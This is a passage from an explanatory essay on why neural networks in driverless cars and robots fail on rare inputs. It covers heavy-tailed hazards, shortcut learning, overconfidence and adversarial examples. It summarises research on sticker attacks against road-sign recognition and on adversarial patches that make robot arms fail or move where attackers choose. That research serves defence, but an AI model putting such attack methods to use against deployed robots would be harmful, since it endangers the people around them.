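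Littlewood's rule would restart the count with each release. Between March and June 2026, Waymo drove about 50 million miles, or roughly 4 million a week. At that pace, showing that a new release matches the human rate would take less than two days without an injury crash, almost four weeks without a serious injury, and well over a year without a death. The rule is probably too strict, since an update seldom changes everything and the old release's miles must be some evidence about the new one. How much evidence they provide depends on how alike the two releases are, which is hard to judge when retraining has changed millions of the network's weights.

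The cars' miles are also not fully independent, because every car runs much the same software. A flood or a power cut can put hundreds of cars in the same unfamiliar situation at once, and if the software handles it badly, they may all fail together. A thousand cars driving through one storm therefore provide much less evidence about storms than the same number of miles driven through many different storms.

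### A long list of rare hazards

Developers want to lower the failure rate as well as measure it. They usually drive until something goes wrong, fix the fault and carry on driving. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argues that this may achieve very little if the failures come from a *heavy tail*, a distribution in which very many kinds of event are each rare but together common enough to matter.

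In a hypothetical example, fleet A faces 100 types of hazard that its software cannot handle, and it meets each type once per million miles on average. Fleet B faces 100,000 such types and meets each one once per billion miles on average. Both fleets begin with one failure per 10,000 miles, so they would look the same in an early test. If engineers repair each type perfectly the first time a car meets it, the chance that a type remains unrepaired after m miles is e^(−m/M), where M is the average distance between encounters with that type.

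| Miles driven | Fleet A: types left | Fleet B: types left | Fleet B: miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 37 | 99,900 | 10,010 |
| 10 million | almost certainly none | 99,005 | 10,100 |
| 1 billion | none | 36,800 | 27,200 |
| 10 billion | none | about 5 | 220 million |

After 10 million miles, fleet A has almost certainly solved its problem. Fleet B's engineers have made nearly a thousand perfect repairs, but their cars go only 1% further between failures. Even at Waymo's present mileage, fleet B would still have 76% of its hazards left. Real repairs are not always perfect, so a real fleet would do worse.

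The rule of three still holds when the tail is heavy. Fleet B's engineers know their failure rate quite accurately, but they cannot lower it by fixing the failures they have seen. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* therefore recommends that cars also learn to detect surprises, so that they can stay safe in situations they have not met before.

### Which fleet do real roads resemble?

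Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide, and later evidence has not settled whether the distribution is heavy-tailed. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that the safety of driverless cars "is won or lost on the so-called edge cases", and asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is one. The ease of inventing such scenes does not show how often cars meet them or how often the software gets them wrong.

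Littlewood reproduces Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of faults in ordinary software, which covered nine IBM products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of running. Unlike in fleet B, the common faults caused most of the failures. In the first product on the list, the most frequent 9% of faults caused about 88% of the failures, and the rarest third caused less than 1%.

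So the answer depends partly on the target. Engineers who wanted that product to fail eight times less often could have done so by repairing the faults they saw, as in fleet A. To make it fail a thousand times less often, they would also have had to find most of the 5,000-year faults, which would have put them in the position of fleet B.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly different measurement from the road: how far the accelerations of human-driven and automated cars deviated from what a neural network predicted from their recent movements. Extreme deviations followed a power law, so their probability fell much more slowly with size than it would on a bell curve. On average, deviations of more than five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as a bell curve implied.

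That factor probably exaggerates how heavy the tail is. If the comparison was with a standard bell curve, about 4% of all observations lay more than five standard deviations from the mean, which is the mathematical maximum for any distribution. The network had probably underestimated the normal spread in at least some of the recordings. The tail may still be heavy, but it consists of sudden braking and swerving. One familiar hazard, such as a car cutting in, could produce many of these movements, so we cannot infer from this result how many kinds of hazard there are.

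Waymo's record is some evidence against an extreme version of fleet B. The company argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week and so regularly meet many situations people find difficult, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that its crash rates would be higher if the cars could not handle them. This argument is persuasive for hazards that cause a good share of ordinary crashes, but much less so for hazards that each occur once in a billion miles, because Waymo would have met only about a quarter of those by now.

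A log of failures sorted by kind would be better evidence. In fleet A, the same few failures would keep recurring until someone repaired them, and then new ones would stop appearing. In fleet B, almost every failure would be of a new kind. Statisticians estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. This is called the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If engineers recorded 1,000 failures in fleet B without repairing any, about 990 would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%. For fleet A, it would be close to zero. Public crash reports do not contain enough detail for this calculation, partly because most failures never lead to a crash, but a company could do it with its internal records.

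The company would first have to decide what counts as one kind of failure. Construction zones could be a single hazard, or thousands if each combination of cones, signs, lighting and workers' gestures counts separately. If retraining a network on one closed lane also teaches it to handle the next, a list of 100,000 hazards may shrink to a few hundred, and fixing failures as the cars encounter them will work. The list will stay long if the network learns to recognise only that particular arrangement of cones.

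## How does a network learn rules that fail only in unusual cases?

Some rules that achieve a low loss in training give wrong answers in situations that the training images seldom or never show. A car that has learned to handle one closed lane may still fail at the next, depending on which rule its network has learned.

### Gaps in the training data

Koopman recommends defining an *edge case* as a situation that is missing from or underrepresented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. Even if workers' bright vests are common on the streets, they are an edge case for a car whose training drives avoided construction zones.

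Koopman pictures the training data as clusters of points, with one cluster for dry roads and another for wet ones. A damp road after rain lies between the clusters, and the network may treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both clusters, so the network has no basis for a response. Both cases are *out-of-distribution inputs*, inputs unlike the training data.

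Some gaps in training data occur by chance. A dry road made slippery by spilled oil is a normal but rare part of driving. If it appears in one image in a million, a random training set of a million images has a 37% chance of containing no example, and otherwise it will usually contain only one or two.

A new combination of familiar things can also be an edge case. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the post of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". A training set could include thousands of people, poles and stop signs and still lack one of these scenes.

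Broader data helps with the gaps that engineers can name, because they can record damp roads or construction zones. It helps much less with combinations of such conditions, which are far too numerous to record.

### Shortcuts

A gap in the training data does little harm if the network has learned a rule that still works there. Often it has learned a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but fails in other conditions. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, and Koopman attributes the problem to the system taking anything yellow for a road sign. IEEE Spectrum reports that Google researchers were surprised to find that a network recognised dumbbells only when an arm was attached. This was presumably because the training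 photographs usually showed someone lifting them.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the location. The network learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around.

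The same thing happens with real images. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and could guess reasonably well because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Many networks also rely more on texture than shape. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks classified it as an elephant.

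### What a shortcut costs in training

A short calculation shows why training does so little to discourage shortcuts. Suppose that half of a million training images show a pedestrian, and that an orange shirt is present when there is a pedestrian and absent when there is not in 99.9% of them. The usual loss for one image is −ln q, where q is the confidence that the network gives to the correct category. A network that knows nothing gives each category 50%, so its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. A network that looks only at shirts does best by being 99.9% confident, which gives an average loss of

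0.999 × (−ln 0.999) + 0.001 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 0.0079.

Relying on the shirt alone therefore removes almost 99% of the loss. Most of the rest comes from the 1,000 images where the shirt is misleading. The network can reduce this remaining loss by learning what a body looks like, but it can also do so by memorising those 1,000 images, in which case it will still misclassify new images where the shirt is misleading.

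The shortcut would do well on an ordinary test. On 10,000 new images from the same source, the shirt rule makes about ten errors, while a rule based on body shape that is right 99.5% of the time makes about fifty. Engineers comparing the two would choose the shirt rule, even though it misses 99% of pedestrians on a street where only 1% wear orange.

Collecting ten million images instead of one million does not change these figures if the shirt still matches the label 99.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about real datasets, which still contain many shortcuts after growing by orders of magnitude. Adding images that break the link between cue and label helps. For example, Geirhos and colleagues report that changing the training data to block a particular shortcut has reduced the reliance on texture. But engineers have to know about a shortcut before they can block it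 this way.

### Equal test scores, different networks

Engineers who repeat the same training on the same data can get networks that fail on different inputs. Training is *underspecified* when it can produce many networks that do equally well on the test set but behave differently on other inputs.

Suppose a very simple network computes

score = a × (orange shirt) + b × (arms and legs),

where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a score above 0.5 means "pedestrian". If the two cues always appear together in training, every pedestrian gets a score of a + b, and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 is perfect. Each training step changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them stays what it was at the random start. A network that starts with a = 0.4 and b = −0.2 ends with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. One that starts with these values swapped ends with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8.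 When a pedestrian in a grey coat comes along, the first network gives a score of 0.2 and misses the person, while the second gives 0.8.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same effect in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The researchers also trained ten copies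 of a network that detects eye disease, and these differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

Larger networks and more data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. D'Amour and colleagues trained 30 copies of BiT, a bigger classifier first trained on a much larger image collection. The table shows how often two copies of the same network disagreed on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

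| Network | Disagreement on ImageNet | Disagreement on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 25.3% |

Some of this disagreement reflects lower accuracy, because two networks that are often wrong will often be wrong in different ways. The spread in accuracy is better evidence. The larger network had a wider spread in one case, images with very low contrast, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points for BiT and 0.8 for ResNet-50.

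### High confidence on unfamiliar images

A network's confidence does not always drop in an edge case, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved for a common type of network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. This makes edge cases more dangerous, because the robot cannot rely on a drop in confidence as a signal to slow down or ask a person for help.

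Neurons in these networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every category's score is a straight-line function of the input. If someone multiplies all the numbers in an input by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. With two categories, the confidence is

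1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)),

which is 73% for a gap of 1, 99.3% for a gap of 5 and 99.995% for a gap of 10. The confidence therefore approaches 100% as the input becomes less and less like anything in the training data.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and recorded its average confidence on other kinds of image. They trained a second network with an added penalty for high confidence on noise. With ten categories, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

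| Images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The penalty worked very well on noise and quite well on house numbers, without reducing accuracy on the original task. It made no difference on the CIFAR-100 photographs. This is discouraging for robotics, because an unfamiliar object on the road looks much more like another photograph than like noise.

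The proof requires only a mild condition on the weights, so it still applies to networks with more layers or more training data. But many current vision models use functions other than ReLU, so engineers have to measure how confident those models are on unfamiliar images.

### Ordinary photographs and odd poses

Around 2018, researchers began to collect unaltered images that showed how common these failures were. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) made images from 30 detailed computer models of vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light. Google's Inception-v3 classifier labelled 83% of the ordinary views correctly. When the researchers chose positions and rotations at random, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%. Rotating an object by only 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct answer into a wrong one.

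The 3.09% figure makes the classifier look worse than it would be on a road, because random poses include many upside-down and distant vehicles that a car would rarely see. But a driverless car still has to recognise a bus lying on its side after a crash. ResNet-50 shared the weakness, misclassifying 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong. Training a network on these difficult poses did not make it much better at recognising other objects of the same categories. Inception-v3 was typically less confident when it was wrong (a median of 0.21) than when it was right (0.41), so its confidence was some help in spotting errors.

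For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded real photographs from public websites, deleted every one that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear examples from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the deletion and 80 after the selection by hand. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. Another network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2% of them correctly, while the researchers estimated that people would get about 90% right.

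Many of the errors came from shortcuts, such as associating snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Networks classified photographs of a swimming alligator variously as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Ten times as much training data improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

### How much larger models have improved

Networks trained on far more varied images have since closed most of this gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of vision models that learned from 5.4 billion images with text from the web. The largest correctly classifies 92.6% of ImageNet-A and 88.2% of ObjectNet, without training on ImageNet's labels. The smallest, with about a twentieth as many weights in its vision network, correctly classifies 62.4% and 71.9%. This difference matters for robots, which may lack the onboard computing power to run the largest model many times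 a second.

The ImageNet-A score also exaggerates the progress. Hendrycks and colleagues chose those photographs because ResNet-50 failed on them, so a different kind of network would probably do better on them even if it had as many weaknesses elsewhere. Repeating the filtering with the new model would produce a new set of photographs that it could not classify. The real improvement is that finding them would probably require searching through many more photographs.

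Shortcuts may also return when engineers adapt a large model to a narrower task. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a rival vision model, describes a test in which researchers kept the largest Perception Encoder model fixed and trained only a new final layer on ImageNet. The adapted model scored 89.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 85.4% in the original paper, but only 89.0% on ImageNet-A and 80.2% on ObjectNet. We would expect this if the new layer had learned shortcuts from ImageNet. However, the comparison is only suggestive because the two teams may have scored the tests differently.

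### Robot arms and moved cameras

Robot controllers learn from far fewer examples than these vision models, and small changes affect them much more. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on simulated robot-arm tasks, then retested them with one thing changed at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed. In the "camera" tests, the researchers moved or adjusted the fixed camera that films the scene. In the "layout" tests, they moved the target object or added other objects.

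| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's starting position | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Further tests suggested that the models had learned shortcuts. Several did well when extra objects appeared but failed much more often when the target was in a new place, so they had probably memorised where to reach. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with a real one. When the researchers changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. In training, the scene alone had probably been enough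 to identify the task, so the models could succeed without using the words.

Fei and colleagues conclude that more varied training makes the models more robust, citing π₀ and π₀-fast as examples. Their results only partly support this. π₀-fast kept most of its performance when the camera moved, but π₀ lost far more than OpenVLA-OFT did, both with a moved camera and with a new starting position.

Changes in lighting no longer affect newer models much in these simulations. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), they lower the success rate of π₀.₅, the successor to π₀, by only 0.8 percentage points. The paper's own model drops 1.6 points when the lighting changes and 1.1 when the background does, but moving the camera reduces its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) suggests that this happens because such models receive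 two-dimensional colour images with no information about where the camera is, so they tend to learn movements that are right only for the viewpoints in the training data.

Researchers are working on this weakness. The method in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a model on images of the same moment from different cameras, so that it learns to produce the same movement from each. The researchers blacked out the wrist camera in all their experiments, because its view stays the same when the other camera moves and the model could have passed the test by relying on it. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), the model instead keeps track of where the camera is relative to the robot's hand. In some of the paper's demonstrations on a real robot, a person carries the camera around while the arm works.

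## Why can a slight change to an image alter its classification?

The changes that made the robot arms fail, such as a moved camera, were easy to see. Networks also make errors after changes too small for a person to notice, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong category, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign the image to that category. They found a change that worked for every image and network they tried. One classifier, AlexNet, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two levels out of 255.

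These altered photographs are called adversarial examples. Random noise causes far fewer errors. When Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits by about 0.06 per pixel in carefully chosen directions, a small network got all of them wrong. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly.

Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for. In another experiment, two networks of the same design learned from separate halves of the digit collection. The second network misclassified 43% of digits altered by 0.1 per pixel to fool the first, compared with 2.7% of digits altered by random noise of the same size.

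Better classifiers still had this weakness. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a sloth that a network classified correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most two brightness levels per pixel, the network classified the photograph as a race car with equally high confidence.

### Many small changes that add up

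Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a network computes its score for "pedestrian" as a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker lowers each number by one brightness level (1/255) where the weight is positive and raises it by one level where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00004, but together they lower it by

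(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9.

That is enough to cut the network's confidence in "pedestrian" from 95% to 5%, by the earlier formula for two categories. In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each number, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even if the change to each pixel stays invisible.

If a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is

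(1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015.

The worst direction is 388 times as effective as a typical random one. A random trial has less than a one in 10^900 chance of producing a shift of even 1, about a sixth of the maximum.

Even in a network with many layers, an attacker can find a damaging direction with little computation. Training computes how the loss L changes with each weight, and the same method shows how L changes with each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which turns the image x into x + ε × sign(∇ₓL). Using this single step, Goodfellow and colleagues made a digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were visible, at a quarter of the full brightness range, but people could still read the digits.

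The argument assumes that the network behaves almost like one weighted sum near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false. The original and altered images lay in different linear regions, and the network's behaviour was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. A weaker version of the argument is compatible with this result, because small effects still add up if the slopes keep roughly the same direction between the original image and the altered one. The argument also helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights.

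### How an error can be both rare and close

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect these altered images to ordinary rare errors. Suppose a tester makes many copies of one photograph and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. Suppose also that the network's errors all lie beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the original. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels there are. The share of copies that the network gets wrong is therefore

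μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The total noise is much larger, because it has a component in each of the 150,528 directions. A typical noisy copy lies σ × √150,528, or about 388σ, from the original.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error | How many times further away a typical noisy copy is |
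|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ | 65 |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.0σ | 55 |

Errors can therefore be very rare among noisy copies of an image even when one is very close to the original. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion noisy copies without an error to show that the error rate is below one in a billion. Even then, an error could be only 6σ away. If σ is one brightness level and the weights are all the same size, as in the earlier calculation, an attacker could cause an error by changing about 2,300 of the image's 150,528 numbers by one level each. Lowering the error rate from one in 100 to one in a billion makes the nearest error only 2.6 times as far away.

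The boundary of a real network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with errors they found by searching. The formula predicted the distance quite well for most test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But they tested it mainly at an error rate of 1%, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolations.

For individual images, the distance at which the search found an error could differ considerably from the prediction. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081 (its formula and error rate imply about 0.11), but the search found an error at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to an image labelled "miniature poodle" was 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The formula failed more clearly for a digit classifier trained to resist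 small changes, because that training had not made the classifier better at handling noise.

The same paper proves that if a network misclassifies one noisy copy in a billion, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 6σ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case because it puts the typical noisy copy farthest from an error. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so it does not establish how close the original photograph is to an error.

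A nearby error matters when someone searches for it or when an ordinary process changes images systematically, but it does not make a robot fail more often if only a one-in-a-billion coincidence would lead to it. Ford and colleagues found a process of this ordinary kind by accident. Their classifier got 57% of some very noisy photographs right, but saving the photographs as JPEG files reduced this to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference.

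### Predictive patterns that people miss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that small changes alter patterns that people do not perceive but that do help to predict the category.

A feature here is any number that a network can compute from an image, such as how furry it looks. With two categories labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, where x is an image and y is its correct label. It is *non-robust* if small changes to the images, chosen to do the most damage, can bring that average down to zero or below. Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful and does not penalise it for being non-robust.

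To test the idea, the researchers slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then gave the photograph that label. To a person, the labels looked wrong. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these photographs still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all photographs from the same category received the same wrong label, so a network relying on the visible shapes would consistently answer wrongly. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly.

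The tiny alterations must have carried real information about the categories. Non-robust features therefore keep working on new photographs from the same source, unlike the orange shirts, which stop predicting pedestrians on a different street. This means an ordinary test set cannot reveal non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes too, and later researchers have disputed the details:

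- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, since a network should then be able to learn good general representations from them alone.
- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
- *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that fooled several networks and obtained frog-like shapes, so people might be able to guess some of the wrong labels.
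- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

A newer explanation is that networks store features in overlapping ways. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, computes scores for 1,000 categories from only 512 numbers. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*, it cannot keep them all separate, so each feature interferes slightly with others.

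Suppose, with invented numbers, that activating any of 100 features also shifts the "pedestrian" feature by 5% as much. A natural photograph that activates three of them at their full strength of 1 shifts the pedestrian feature by at most 0.15. An attacker who activates all 100 at a fifth of full strength can shift it by 1. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments with toy models and ResNet-18 which suggest that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. This fits quite well with Goodfellow's explanation, since in both the attacker adds up many small effects that normally cancel out or never occur together.

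### Altered road signs and real cars

These experiments altered image files directly, but someone attacking a robot would usually have to alter the scene in front of its camera. Between 2017 and 2024, several research groups altered scenes with stickers and printed posters. Some prevented a network from detecting real road signs, and others made it detect signs that were not there.

Commercial cars have proved much harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested sign-hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed stickers to fool publicly available networks and relied on the same stickers fooling the cars. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, network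 and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. However, an attack worked every time against some of the cars' functions.

Wang and colleagues think a major reason is the cars' memory. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If a sticker works 95% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is only 0.95^20, or 36%. Memory makes it easier to get a fake sign accepted. A poster that the car detects as a sign only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of being detected at least once in 20 chances, and the car then keeps a nonexistent sign in memory. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the four cars, so the low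 success rate they found does not show that those cars resist fake signs.

Distance and motion also change what the camera sees, so a sticker has to work at many sizes and angles. A printed pattern does not change the distances that lidar measures with laser pulses, so lidar could still detect a pedestrian whom the camera had missed. It would help less with a speed limit sign, because the important information is printed on a flat surface. Researchers have also jammed or deceived cameras, lidar and radar. The tests on the four cars involved only camera-based sign recognition, so they do not show how a robotaxi that combines several sensors would respond.

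### Patches that stop robot arms

Robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models have been easier to disrupt. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test on a real arm, with 50 trials per task in each condition. An adversarial patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. The attack required some information from inside the model and the beginning of a run, so it could not have been used on a completely closed system.

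Some of the damage in such tests can come simply from putting something new in the scene. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured this with the OpenVLA model on simulated tasks. The model failed 23.5% of the time without a patch and 39.5% of the time with a patch that wasn't designed to cause failures. Patches designed to do so, but without access to the model's weights, raised the failure rate to 86.0% in one setting and 79.3% in another meant to represent physical patches. With full access, the attackers made the model fail every time. In a separate demonstration, a printed patch made a real robot arm move to a position the attackers had chosen and stay there. The arm resumed its task when someone removed the patch.

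*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports patches that transfer between different robot models. On a real robot, a patch caused failure in every run of three tasks, but the researchers ran each task only three times. The paper also reports a large gap between simulated and physical attacks. Real scenes contain more clutter, motion blur and distortion, and the robot's smoothing of its own movements can partly correct a bad command. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) uses a single patch against different models and tasks. Attackers place it on or near the object they want the robot to fail to handle. The paper still describes practical physical constraints as a challenge.

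The arms and the cars may have given different results as much because of how they were tested as because of the robots themselves. Wang and colleagues tested finished products whose software they could not inspect, while the arms ran research models. Neither result shows how often anyone would attack a working robot.

### Training on the worst changes

The main defence is *adversarial training*. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the altered image with its original label. Training therefore minimises

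the average over all examples of [the largest loss that any allowed change can cause],

instead of the average loss on unaltered images.

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced their digit classifier's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9% in this way. Training on random noise of the same size still left the error rate at 86.2%, as expected from the calculation with 150,528 inputs. Many other defences failed against better attacks. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones.

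*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, using 186 robust models published up to 2024. The table gives averages for the 166 models tested with a limit on how much each number in an image could change. The last column compares each model's accuracy on unaltered images with that of a normally trained network of the same or a similar design.

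| Photographs | Largest change to each number | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels of 255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 75.28% under attack. The best normally trained model classified 99.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, so the robust one made about 13 times as many errors on them. Part of this difference comes from the networks' designs, but the extra errors would still be a serious drawback for a robot that may never be attacked.

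Ilyas and colleagues' theory helps to explain why making a network more robust lowers its accuracy, because a network that gives up non-robust features loses real information. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this with the storage explanation, because features need to overlap less when a network has fewer of them to store. Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss of accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) claims a better balance between accuracy and robustness than nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, using a small network.

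Adversarial training can also make a network worse in ordinary conditions. Ford and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on images with blur or noise but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. On the images with the lowest contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the normally trained one. Engineers who chose the adversarially trained network for its robustness might therefore make a delivery robot less safe in fog.

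The accuracy measured under attack is also an upper limit, since a stronger attack could lower it. Only a mathematical proof could guarantee a minimum, and even a proof would cover just the changes that the engineers had allowed for. For example, a proof for changes of up to eight brightness levels per pixel would not cover a sticker, which can change a small group of pixels from black to white.

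## Can people predict which inputs a network will get wrong?

Engineers can train a network only against changes they have thought of, so they need to be good at guessing where it will fail. They can estimate how often it will be wrong from a random sample of labelled tests. People can also learn to recognise many of the kinds of situation that cause errors, especially if they can watch the network at work. They are much worse at predicting whether it will get a particular image wrong.

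### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

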